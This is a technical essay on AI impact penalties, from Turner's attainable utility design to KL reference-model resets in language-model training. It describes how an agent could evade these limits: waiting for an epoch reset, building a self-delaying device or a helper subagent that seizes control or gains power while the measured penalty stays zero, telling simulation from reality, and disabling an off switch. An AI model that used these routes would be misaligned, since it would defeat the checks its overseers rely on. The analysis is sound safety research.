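| 1 | Opens the door, then nothing for two steps | Q₁ |
| 2 | Opens the door, walks, then nothing for one step | Q₂ |
| 3 | Opens the door, walks, sits down | Q₃ |

If the agent treated the plan as one action, the penalty for this goal would be |Q₃ − Q₀|. Step by step, it is |Q₁ − Q₀| + |Q₂ − Q₁| + |Q₃ − Q₂|. The three differences add up to Q₃ − Q₀, and the absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, so the stepwise penalty is at least as large as the penalty for the whole plan. This is true for every goal and therefore for the weighted total, and splitting any step in two can't lower the penalty either. For example, if the attainable utilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 for the single action and 0.3 for the three steps.

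Turner's proposal compares each action with skipping that action, so the baseline moves. This doesn't conceal any impact, because the comparisons form a chain. Opening the door and then doing nothing is the "action" future for the first step and the "inaction" future for the second, so Q₁ appears in both comparisons and cancels in the total.

The chain breaks if the agent looks only one step ahead each time, because the "action" future of one step then ends before the "inaction" future of the next and the two no longer match. A delayed harm, such as the falling vase, can then go uncounted. Turner's design avoids this by extending every future to the same end time, which works like the inaction rollout.

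The proof also assumes that the agent's forecast for a shared future stays the same from one step to the next. If the agent opens the door and then discovers that the wind is stronger than it thought, the new forecast becomes the baseline for the next step, and the difference is never added to the total. If the agent has a good model of the world, such surprises should average out, but with a biased model a large impact could go uncounted.

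### The button and the stored total

A budget that applies to each plan separately does not limit the agent's total impact across plans. Turner illustrates this with a button that the agent expects to bring 0.5 utility at a penalty of 0.1 per press. The agent would never plan more than five presses, because the penalty for five equals the utility it expects from the button. But if it presses once and nothing happens, it makes a new plan, in which it again expects 0.5 utility from the next press at a penalty of 0.1. Unless it revises its estimate of the button, it will keep pressing for as long as the presses fail. After 20 failures the penalties add up to 2, twice the budget, although every plan was well within it.

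Turner's solution stores the penalties for past actions and subtracts their sum from the value of any plan that involves further action. The first press is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If each press fails, the next four are worth 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the agent stops after four presses, or five at most.

Counting past penalties against the next step would be the sunk cost fallacy in ordinary decision-making, since past losses shouldn't affect whether that step is worthwhile, but here the limit on impact depends on it. The limit also requires that a plan to do nothing for the rest of the period be exempt from the stored sum. If the agent subtracted past penalties from both acting and doing nothing, they would cancel out and have no effect on its choice.

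Taken literally, the exemption makes the rule stricter than a plain budget. Suppose an agent has ten small jobs, each adding 0.1 utility and incurring a penalty of 0.025. Doing all ten is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent starts. After eight jobs, it has stored penalties of 0.2. The last two would add 0.2 utility, but continuing would subtract the stored 0.2 plus another 0.05, so the agent stops with two jobs undone and four fifths of its budget unused. Stopping early is a much smaller problem than never stopping, but designers would have to allow for it.

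### When the total goes back to zero

Turner divides the agent's life into epochs, suggests something like 100 years for each, and resets the running total to zero at the start of every new one. The limit is N units per epoch, so ten epochs allow 10N. Few people would object to this with 100-year epochs, but short epochs would make the limit much weaker.

Turner would have preferred to do without epochs but found no good way. If the agent looked infinitely far ahead, the measured effect of one paperclip, which serves as the unit of impact, would probably shrink to nothing. If it always looked a fixed distance ahead of the present, it might make plans that it would later abandon. Turner lists as a flaw of the design that consequences have less time to show up in the comparison towards the end of an epoch, so an agent may do better by waiting, or by delaying an effect until the total has been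 cleared. One suggested remedy is for people to commit to shutting down any agent that idles for a long time and then resumes work.

The method for choosing N has the same problem on a smaller scale. Turner recommends starting with a very small budget and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. If the designers raise the budget from 1 to 10 units, one unit at a time, and each trial starts with an empty record, the trials together allow 55 units of impact, even though the last budget is only 10. To limit the total impact of the search, the designers would have to keep their own running total across trials.

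### No credit for undoing harm

Because the total adds up absolute values, no action can reduce it. Turner presents this as an advantage because it gives the agent no reason to offset its earlier impact. But useful repairs, such as closing a door, also use up the budget.

Penalties also grow as the steps get shorter. Suppose that as a robot moves about, the attainable utility of some goal alternates between 0.50 and 0.51, changing once a second. Over a minute, the total change is 0 if measured as a single action, but 0.6 if measured in 60 one-second steps. A budget that suits a machine acting once a minute could paralyse the same machine acting once a second. Turner later reported a tentative reformulation that would give the same total for any step size.

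Steps can also be too coarse. One reader of the proposal imagined an agent that submits its actions in groups of three. If the first action in a group sharply reduces the agent's abilities and the third sharply increases them, the changes cancel and the dangerous detour goes unmeasured. Turner replied that impact should be measured along the whole path and that real actions are probably fine enough for this. The reader accepted the fix but pointed out that the argument for safety must have had a gap, since it hadn't mentioned step size. That seems right, because the proof shows that an agent cannot gain by dividing its steps more finely but doesn't establish how fine they have to be to start with.

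### Would such an agent do anything?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that Turner had made a long list of properties an impact measure should have and left out usefulness. Shah noted that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy almost the whole list but would also stop the agent from ever acting.

Shah saw several ways in which Turner's design could come close to this. People might be used to the paperclip device, while any other action made them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Being switched off changes the attainable utility of every goal, so even a small change in its probability could count as many paperclips' worth of impact. The ban on enlarging the unit could also rule out half of what the agent could do, if about half of all actions happen to raise the unit slightly. Using the smallest unit ever measured restricts the agent further.

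Turner called the point about the ban a great one and agreed that the design should be more lenient in places. Turner responded to the general charge by saying that nobody had yet named a goal that the agent could not pursue in some low-impact way. The design excluded certain methods, Turner said, and raising N would eventually allow useful ones. Shah doubted that any measure could be free of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI useful. Shah gave designing a robot to care for elderly people as an example of a task where the approach would probably fail.

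The disagreement depends on whether useful plans have much less impact than catastrophic ones. In later work Turner calculated how large the gap has to be. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Then, as the designers raise the budget, a catastrophic plan cannot become the agent's first choice until the budget is at least three times what a reasonable plan needed, so careful designers would have time to stop. But the calculation compares single plans. If a catastrophe has ten times the impact of a reasonable plan, ten reasonable plans in a row may match it, and only a total carried over from one plan to the next would prevent that.

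### The tests kept the price and dropped the budget

The first published version left out the features that bound the sum. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent this reward for taking action a in state s:

reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the listed goals if it does nothing, and λ is a fixed weight. The formula contains no N, no stored total and no epoch. When a reader raised a problem with the budget, Turner agreed that the paper's version "doesn't bound lifetime returns" and so lacks the desirable properties of the 2018 design. The change was probably made for a practical reason. The 2018 agent evaluates its whole history, whereas the 2019 agents learned a table of values for each state and action. Adding a stored total would have required a separate table for every level of past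 impact.

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, each with a single possible side effect, and 30 randomly generated goals for the penalty. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. The learning agent failed the test with an off switch because it compared only one step ahead. Consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Disabling it at once therefore incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250. The experiments also partly support Shah's worry, because at any λ above 1 the agent never completed a task that ended the episode. Its reward for doing so was 1 − λ, which is negative for those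 values.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provided a harder test, in which many small harms could accumulate. Its environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, where a dead cell on a grid comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells to earn points. Green patterns in its way are often fragile and do not affect its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of the episode with how they would have been if the agent had done nothing, so it measures accumulated damage.

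Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. The penalty used just one auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from 100,000 frames of random exploration. The agent first spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with one trained with the same standard algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

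| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns near cells that spawn at random | 111% | 39% |

The study had three other conditions. One was a second standard algorithm without a penalty. Another used a cruder auxiliary goal and did well only on the task with random spawning. The third penalized every difference from the starting grid. On the three tasks without random spawning, this penalty limited side effects about as well as the main method or better, but the agent earned less reward. With random spawning, where the grid changes by itself, the agent trained with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

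These results are good for a penalty that includes no information about green cells, though they vary a lot. In a second set of runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. The researchers had also tuned their settings on that task and tested each agent in the environments where it had trained. At a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

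In SafeLife, the agent received a penalty at each step, based on a comparison between its action and doing nothing at that moment, with no record of earlier steps. The penalty reduced the damage by between a quarter and almost three quarters, but nothing in the formula would make the agent stop after ruining a certain number of patterns. With a discount factor of 0.97, the agent also looked only about 33 steps ahead, while episodes in one task lasted about 780 steps. None of these experiments tested whether a running total works.

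### Limits on total cost

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to state such a limit. A Markov decision process is a model in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each action and asks the agent to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ B.

The 2019 and 2020 papers mention this approach and set it aside because designers cannot list every constraint that matters. The objection is reasonable for specific prohibitions, such as not spilling paint, but weaker for a single constraint on the sum of attainable-utility penalties, which wouldn't require a list of harms.

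It matters more for drift that the constraint limits only the expected total. At each of 100 steps, an agent with a limit of 40 hectares could clear one hectare with an independent probability of 0.4. Its expected total is exactly 40, so it satisfies the constraint, but it would clear more than 40 hectares in about 46 percent of runs. An agent that cleared nothing in half of all runs and 80 hectares in the other half would also satisfy the constraint.

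To make the limit hold in every run, the designer has to include the remaining budget in the state. It starts at B and falls by the amount each action uses, and the agent may not take an action that uses more than what is left. Turner's stored total serves the same purpose. If other people are clearing land too, or trees are growing back, the agent can't work out its balance from the forest alone. The same view could mean that it has cleared 5 hectares or 39, and it has to act differently in the two cases. An outside monitor could stop the agent at 40 without telling it the balance, but then the agent couldn't save part of its budget for closing the door or parking the car. Including the balance makes the problem larger. With whole-number amounts and a budget of 40, there are 41 possible balances, so each original state becomes 41.

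Recent work on guaranteed limits has gone in a different direction. Overman and Bayati criticise the original attainable utility method for offering no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about the outcome. Their own method adjusts the weight after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is a score between 0 and 1 for how bad the outcome was, and α is the average loss the designer will tolerate. Bad outcomes raise the weight and safe ones lower it, with η setting the size of the adjustment. If a high enough weight reliably makes the agent choose harmless actions, the long-run average loss stays at or below α, even when an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the measured rates came close to their targets.

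This limits the rate of bad outcomes, so the total can still grow without limit. At a target of 1 percent, a million actions allow about 10,000 bad outcomes. The method also relies on the loss counting each small harm. If clearing one hectare counts as zero loss, λ falls by η × α with each hectare cleared, and the agent would face a lower penalty for the hundredth hectare than for the first.

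## A helper agent built one step at a time

A running total cannot limit an AI's impact if every step adds zero to it. In 2018 a reader of Turner's proposal described how an agent could make every step add zero while working to seize control.

### One hundred steps that measure as zero

Suppose an agent can seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, and that doing so is the best way to begin on every goal in its penalty, since control helps with almost anything. Part of Turner's penalty compares the agent's attainable utilities (how well it could pursue each goal) right after an action with what they would be after a pause. A pause normally delays the seizure by one step. Each step of progress therefore leaves the agent slightly better off than a pause would, and this difference adds to the penalty.

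To avoid this, the agent first builds a device that watches it for the next 100 steps. If the agent never pauses in that time, the device delays it for one step at the end. Otherwise, the device does nothing.

| What the agent does | Plan complete after | Delay from the device | In control after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a pause | 100 steps | 1 step | 101 steps |
| Pauses once, at any point | 101 steps | none | 101 steps |

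Continuing and pausing are now equally good for every goal, so the penalty is zero at each of the 100 steps. The agent never pauses, and it takes control having used its impact budget only to build the device. The comparison fails similarly when two AIs would each do a job if the other did not, because removing either AI would not change the outcome.

Turner replied that building the device incurs a penalty, because it makes every goal take one step longer. The reader thought that ordinary useful work incurs penalties of the same size, so a limit on the total penalty that allowed any useful work at all would probably allow the device too.

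Turner also had two stronger defences. One was the other part of the penalty, which compares futures in which the agent does nothing until the end of the epoch. The device doesn't affect those futures, so the reader added a second device, which starts undoing everything the agent has done as soon as it detects that the agent has stopped permanently. The clean-up happens in every simulated future, because the agent always stops there, but it never starts in reality because the agent keeps working.

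This doesn't contradict Turner's proof that an agent gains nothing by splitting a plan into finer steps. The proof shows that the step penalties add up to at least the measured change between the first future and the last, and that change is zero if the second device works perfectly. Turner doubted the device could work perfectly, since cleaning up uses energy and has effects of its own.

The other defence was a filter called intent verification, which blocks any action that serves the agent's own goal no better than doing nothing. It would stop the agent from building a device to delay itself. But the reader argued that it would also block useful actions. If a paperclip takes five actions to make, the first is useful only if the other four follow. The filter evaluates the first action as if a single-minded maximizer took over afterwards, and that maximizer might seize control instead of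 finishing the paperclip. Turner considered these cases false positives that tuning could reduce, and the exchange ended without agreement. The simplified penalties that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 and 2020 had neither defence.

### A helper that does the work

Stuart Armstrong developed the idea in 2020, with a second robot in place of the device. The example in *Appendix* is a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The agent gets a reward when a robot stands on the button. The corridor has alcoves with special squares, and a robot that reaches one of these can then teleport anywhere. Only a teleporting robot can reach a second button, which is red. The penalty is based on changes in how soon the agent could reach the red button, which serves as a measure of its power.

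The agent starts two moves from a teleporter. With a heavy enough penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest one. It reaches the blue button without gaining any power, so the penalty works as intended up to this point.

But suppose the agent can build a helper from parts within reach. The agent stays two moves from the teleporter while it builds, so its own power doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, while the helper walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The agent prefers this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper. Requiring the agent to press the button itself wouldn't help much, because the helper could carry the agent there.

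Once the helper exists, the stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent for letting it act. If the agent does nothing, the actual state and the comparison state are identical, so the penalty is zero under every deviation measure, as Armstrong points out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Only the penalty for building the helper could have prevented this.

The agent can avoid that penalty by choosing the order of its steps. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong has the agent assemble the helper without legs, program it to stand still for two turns and then do as it pleases, and attach the legs last. None of these steps makes the agent's own route to the red button longer or shorter. In more complicated worlds, the helper would have to assist or obstruct the agent just enough to keep the agent's measured ability constant.

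Inaction rollouts simulate what happens if the agent does nothing more. They partly solve this problem because the simulated future includes the helper's activity. A commenter on Armstrong's analysis argued that designers could choose the goals in the penalty so that any helper would affect at least one of them. For example, they could include the goal of reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed.

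Armstrong replied that it isn't enough to show that the helper incurs some penalty. The penalty would have to be larger than for other useful plans, since designers will set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something. A helper can control its effects very precisely, and the agent incurs no further penalties once it stops acting, so building a helper could still be the lowest-penalty way to get the task done.

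The rollouts must also simulate what the agent will actually do. Otherwise, the helper can tell the simulation from reality. Its program can then protect the agent's measured abilities whenever the agent behaves as in the simulation, and ignore the penalty as soon as the agent does anything else. If the rollouts simulate inaction and the agent really is inactive, the helper cannot distinguish the two, and the stepwise baseline works like a fixed inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the helper.

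### Which penalties survive a helper

With a fixed inaction baseline, the outcome depends on what the penalty measures. Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it is defined by what one particular agent could do. Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical, but a weighted list of facts about the world, such as air pressure and stock prices, is not.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Fixed inaction baseline |
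|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | helper escapes | helper counts |
| The agent's loss of ability (relative reachability) | helper escapes | helper counts |
| The agent's gain in ability | helper escapes | helper mostly escapes |
| Any change in the agent's ability (attainable utility) | helper escapes | gains mostly escape, losses count |

In the first row, a helper that clears 100 hectares of forest makes the forest 100 hectares smaller, just as it would be if anyone else had cleared them.

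The penalty counts losses of ability because an agent and its helper together can do at least as much as the agent alone. If the penalty keeps the agent's own loss below some level, the pair's loss stays below it too. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent has to give its legs to the helper. It can then no longer walk to the red button, and the penalty counts that loss. The agent can avoid this penalty only by building a helper that would go to the button if ordered to, in which case the ability still exists.

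The same inequality is a problem for the designer when the penalty is for gains, because the agent and its helper may together be far more powerful than the agent alone, and the penalty measures only the agent. Armstrong illustrates this with a short corridor to the blue button that passes close to the red one, and a long corridor that stays at least eight squares away from it. An agent with a heavy penalty on its ability to press the red button takes the long corridor. But a helper can take the short one while the agent waits at the start, its own ability unchanged.

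This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the helper obeyed when the agent shouted "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed at any moment, and the penalty would rise as the helper came near it. The agent therefore programs the helper to ignore such orders. The helper still can't go over the red button, because the agent could then get it pressed just by waiting. But the helper may acquire any amount of power as long as it doesn't press the button. This is a much weaker restriction than the original penalty, which stops an agent from acquiring the power to press the button at all.

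To include the helper's abilities in the measure, designers would need to define a helper. Armstrong compares the helper to a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither can turn south, the boulder because of its momentum and the helper because of its programming. It isn't clear what formula would count the helper's turn as possible and the boulder's as impossible. In the most extreme version, the helper locks the agent in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise, so the penalty applies to a powerless machine.

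The attainable utility penalty was meant to stop an AI from gaining power, but in these results, once the AI has a helper, the penalty only limits its losses of power. In 2018, Turner listed among the proposal's properties that creating a high-impact successor would count for about as much as being one. Armstrong's examples are evidence against that claim, at least for the later versions of the penalty.

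### Turner's penalty on the agent's own goal

Turner accepted that an agent could manipulate the goals in its penalty. For example, it could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing one of those goals and keeps its score at the original level. The agent's measured ability would then stay constant however much real power it gained.

Turner's 2020 response was to replace the list of goals with the agent's own task. A machine that held back the agent's ability to do its task would defeat the purpose of building it. In the new formula, V(s) is the best total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, nothing) is the best it can expect if it spends the first step doing nothing. The penalty for action a is

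λ × max(V(after a) − V(after nothing), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, nothing)).

The weight λ works as before. The numerator compares the agent's prospects after acting with its prospects after a pause. It leaves out the reward from the action because Turner wanted to penalise the agent for gaining power, not for doing its job. The "max" ensures that the agent isn't penalised for losing ability, which it should be free to do. The denominator is how much the agent loses by wasting one step. Turner included it because a very capable agent may already be close to its maximum, so even a dangerous gain in power would be small in absolute terms. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is the best plan, and the agent does nothing.

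Suppose the best plan is worth 100 and a pause loses 1, so waiting first is worth 99. One action earns a reward of 1 at once and leaves prospects of 100, the same as after a pause, so it has no penalty. Another action earns nothing now but raises future prospects to 101, and its penalty is λ × (101 − 100) / 1, or λ. The agent can collect rewards without penalty but is penalized for becoming better at collecting them.

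In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with the earlier penalty disabled its switch at any λ up to 1, but with the new formula it did so only up to 0.125. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test, and critics soon raised problems with the idea itself. Shah asked what it would mean to pursue a cure for cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Another critic imagined an AI tasked with designing viruses in a laboratory. If an escaped virus killed everyone but didn't help the AI design more viruses, the formula would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for the pandemic.

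### The helper returns

Armstrong found that a helper could defeat the new penalty as well. Suppose the agent can build a helper in N turns, and this is close to the best plan for its task. The agent programs the helper to hold it back for a turn if the helper is finished on time, and then start maximising the task reward. If the helper is finished a turn late, it starts maximising at once. At every turn, continuing to build and pausing lead to the same prospects, so the penalty's numerator is zero. Once the helper is built, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

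This is the 100-step device again, with the agent's own goal in place of the list. Under Turner's formula, if building the helper were the best plan, pausing would be equally good, the denominator would be zero and the rule would make the agent wait. But if some other plan is slightly better, the denominator is positive and the penalty for building the helper is still zero.

Armstrong concluded that the helper was one example of a more general flaw. These penalties are defined by what the agent could do in future, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change the penalty. For instance, a robot that could stop itself from turning while it walks could go straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it. Turner broadly agreed, and wondered whether some design might leave the agent with no incentive to restrict itself.

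### Paying to be restricted

Armstrong worked this out in a second gridworld without a helper. A robot starts 8 squares from a blue button, which it is meant to press, and 7 squares from a red button, which it has no reason to press. The penalty depends on changes in the robot's ability to reach the red button, measured by γ raised to the number of turns it would need. On the direct route to the blue button, the robot comes within 3 squares of the red one and then moves back to 7 squares away. A detour of 46 squares takes it as far as 30 squares from the red button before it returns to 7.

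If the penalties are not discounted, the step penalties on the way to the red button add up to γ³ − γ⁷, because the intermediate terms cancel. Those on the way back add up to the same amount, so the direct route has a total penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷).

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a number of turns. The distances fit a straight corridor running east, with the red button 3 squares south of its middle. If the robot blocks itself for 12 turns, it can reach the red button on turn 15 at the earliest, by going to the middle of the corridor, waiting until the block ends and then walking south. Its ability to reach the button falls from γ⁷ to γ¹⁵, and it receives a single penalty for the difference.

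After that, it can walk to the blue button without penalty. It arrives on turn 8 and could still be back in the middle by turn 12. At every point along the way, the earliest it could reach the red button is turn 15, whether it takes the next step or pauses. With γ = 0.9 and the reward and penalty weight both set to 1, the totals are as follows.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
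| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.430 | 0.501 | −0.071 |
| Long detour | 0.008 | 0.872 | −0.864 |
| Block south, then direct route | 0.430 | 0.272 | 0.158 |

The robot would stay where it is without the block, but with the block it takes the route that the penalty had discouraged. It incurs a penalty of 0.272 for giving up moves that it would never have made.

Armstrong calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would give up reward now to limit its own choices later. Economists and decision theorists usually regard this as a defect because others can exploit the agent. For example, anyone who owned the means of blocking the robot could charge it up to 0.158 to do so. A fixed baseline doesn't remove the robot's incentive to limit itself. The robot's ability in the comparison world is then always γ⁷, so it benefits from ensuring that it can never reach the red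 button in fewer than 7 turns.

One commenter pointed out that self-restriction can be good, since designers might be glad if an agent gained a narrow ability suited to its task and gave up the general power that would otherwise come with it. That seems right for the robot, which becomes temporarily less able to press the red button. It is less reassuring when the restriction applies only to the agent and not to a helper.

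Shah observed that the inconsistency depends on how one models the block. An agent whose reward depends only on the current state and action normally has no reason to limit its later choices. Armstrong's example treats the block as something outside the environment that still affects the penalty. If designers model the block as part of the environment, each state has to include whether the robot is blocked and for how long. The robot is then consistent, because it is moving to a state with lower penalties.

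Its behaviour is the same under either description. At the start of the corridor, an unblocked robot's first step has a penalty of 0.9⁶ − 0.9⁷, or about 0.053, while the same step by a blocked robot has none. As Shah put it, the reward now depends on whether the agent's actions are restricted, which nobody intended. Including the block in the model makes this dependence visible but doesn't remove it.

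### A comparison the AI cannot arrange

Adding up steps works only if each step is measured against something the AI cannot manipulate. In the forest example, a budget of 40 hectares limits the total if someone measures the forest itself against a baseline that the AI doesn't influence. The AI then can't gain extra hectares by building a helper or restricting its own movements. But if the measure is how much forest the AI could clear, that amount may stay constant while a helper clears everything.

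Measuring the world directly has problems that the ability measures were supposed to avoid. Designers must choose which facts to include, and a fixed baseline brings back interference and offsetting. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if it is ordinary water, so the designer must know something about what they want before deciding whether the spill should count.

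No published measure of an agent's own power appears to have solved this problem since 2020. Replying to Armstrong's first example, Turner called the problem the main remaining open challenge in impact measurement. Turner was still hopeful, because several supposedly fatal objections to attainable utility had turned out to be fixable design choices, but conceded that none of the improvements so far had fixed this one. Armstrong's argument is still theoretical. It uses constructed examples and some general mathematics, and Armstrong hasn't shown how easily a real AI could build a helper with the right properties. Still, an AI capable enough to need a limit on its power would also be the most likely to find such a plan.

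Most later proposals measure something else. Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for remaining able to do future tasks, measuring lost abilities against a fixed baseline. By Armstrong's reasoning, a helper shouldn't undermine this reward, but the reward wasn't meant to limit gains in power. For each action, Nayebi's control meter adds an amount set by the designer, which the agent can't lower by restricting its own future. The meter would limit what a helper does only if the helper's actions counted towards the same total.

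## Fixed and reset reference models in language-model training

Researchers have mostly tested impact penalties in small artificial worlds, but developers of language models routinely use a penalty with the same structure. During reinforcement learning, the penalty reduces a model's reward as the model moves away from a reference model, which serves as the baseline and is usually a frozen copy from the start of this training. Some developers keep the reference model fixed and others periodically replace it with a newer copy, so their experiments show what moving a baseline does in practice.

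### The penalty

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every possible token a probability. The usual measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ reference) = sum over all tokens a of π(a) × log(π(a) / reference(a)).

KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely a token is under the trained model than under the reference, averaged over what the trained model writes. Suppose the reference answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the trained model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the two models assigned the same probabilities. Swapping the models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance.

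Training then looks for the model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ reference),

where β is the weight of the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the use of this objective for language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. If β is 0, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, and training may erase abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

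The penalty also protects against flaws in the reward. The reward often comes from a second model, which developers train on answers from the original model to predict which answers people prefer. If the language model starts producing answers very different from those examples, some may score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

### A limit on each update and a limit on the total

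Most training methods include another limit, which is easy to confuse with this one. The model writes a batch of answers, and training adjusts it to make the better answers more likely. The common algorithms PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its probability under the model that wrote the batch. Once this ratio leaves a set range, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. NVIDIA, for example, used a range of 0.8 to 1.4 in the training described below.

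This limits each step, and the limit resets with every batch. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.4 per batch, it can go from one in a million to more than one in three in 38 batches without leaving the range. Only the comparison with the original model would show the total change.

A KL penalty can serve either purpose, depending on the reference model. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), PPO originally used the previous version of the model as its reference, but developers who train language models to follow human preferences almost always use the initial model.

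### Ten small shifts and one large one

A machine that outputs random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 can stand in for the language model to show the effect of moving the reference. If training shifts the centre of the curve by d, the KL divergence is d²/2, so a shift of 1 gives a divergence of 0.5. Ten such shifts in the same direction give divergences that add up to 5 if each is measured from the one before, but the divergence between the start and the end is 50.

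KL divergence, like the squared penalty, breaks the condition that a combined change should be penalized no more than the sum of its parts. The problem extends beyond bell curves. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which the divergence for a small change in a model's parameters grows with the square of that change. In the bell-curve example, a developer could fix the problem by adding the square roots of the steps' divergences. Ten steps then total 7.07, the same as one shift of 10.

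The understated total affects what the model learns. If each unit of shift earns a reward of 1 and β is 1, training with a fixed reference stops at a shift of 1, but each reset makes a further shift of 1 worthwhile.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The best model under the objective is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Repeating this k times multiplies the original probability by exp(k × reward/β), again before rescaling. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds with resets therefore give the same optimum as one round with a fixed reference and a weight of β/k. As the rounds continue, the effective weight approaches zero and the limit on total change disappears, much as it did for impact baselines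 that reset at each reward.

### Why developers reset the reference

A fixed reference also limits useful learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of projects that train models to reason, describes a test by the developers of Skywork-OR1 in which the penalty kept their model so close to the reference that its score on a mathematics competition levelled off. They dropped the penalty, as did several other projects. Two projects that kept it also reported substantial improvements, however.

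NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) method keeps the penalty for diverging from a reference model but resets that model during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL addresses the problem that training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long training run at NVIDIA that used such resets. The researchers started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The penalty weight was only 0.0001. When they extended the first run, the model's programming score fell sharply. They replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted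 the optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into parameter changes. The scores rose again, with all other settings unchanged.

The training went through eight runs, with further resets when scores fell or stopped improving. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. It is unclear how much the new references contributed, because each reset also restarted the optimizer, and later runs changed the data, the rewards and the number of answers sampled per question. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead used a regular schedule for a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the reference with the model's latest version every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

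*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical argument for resets. It constructs a case in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic training algorithm with a fixed reference, or none, first moves the model towards answers that are good but not the best. The best answer becomes so rare that recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A strong penalty for moving away from a fixed reference would prevent this, but it would also keep the model from getting close to the best performance. The purpose of repeated resets here is to remove the limit on total change, so that the model can reach the optimum even with a strong penalty in each round.

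### Fixed, reset and absent references compared

Ackermann and colleagues compared the options directly on two tasks. In one, models summarised Reddit posts, and a separate, larger model served as the true judge. In the other, models followed general instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The researchers tuned the penalty weight for each method. The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated above a standard answer.

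| Task and model size | No penalty | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | – | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 billion | – | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5 billion | – | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | – | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
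| Instructions, Qwen 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

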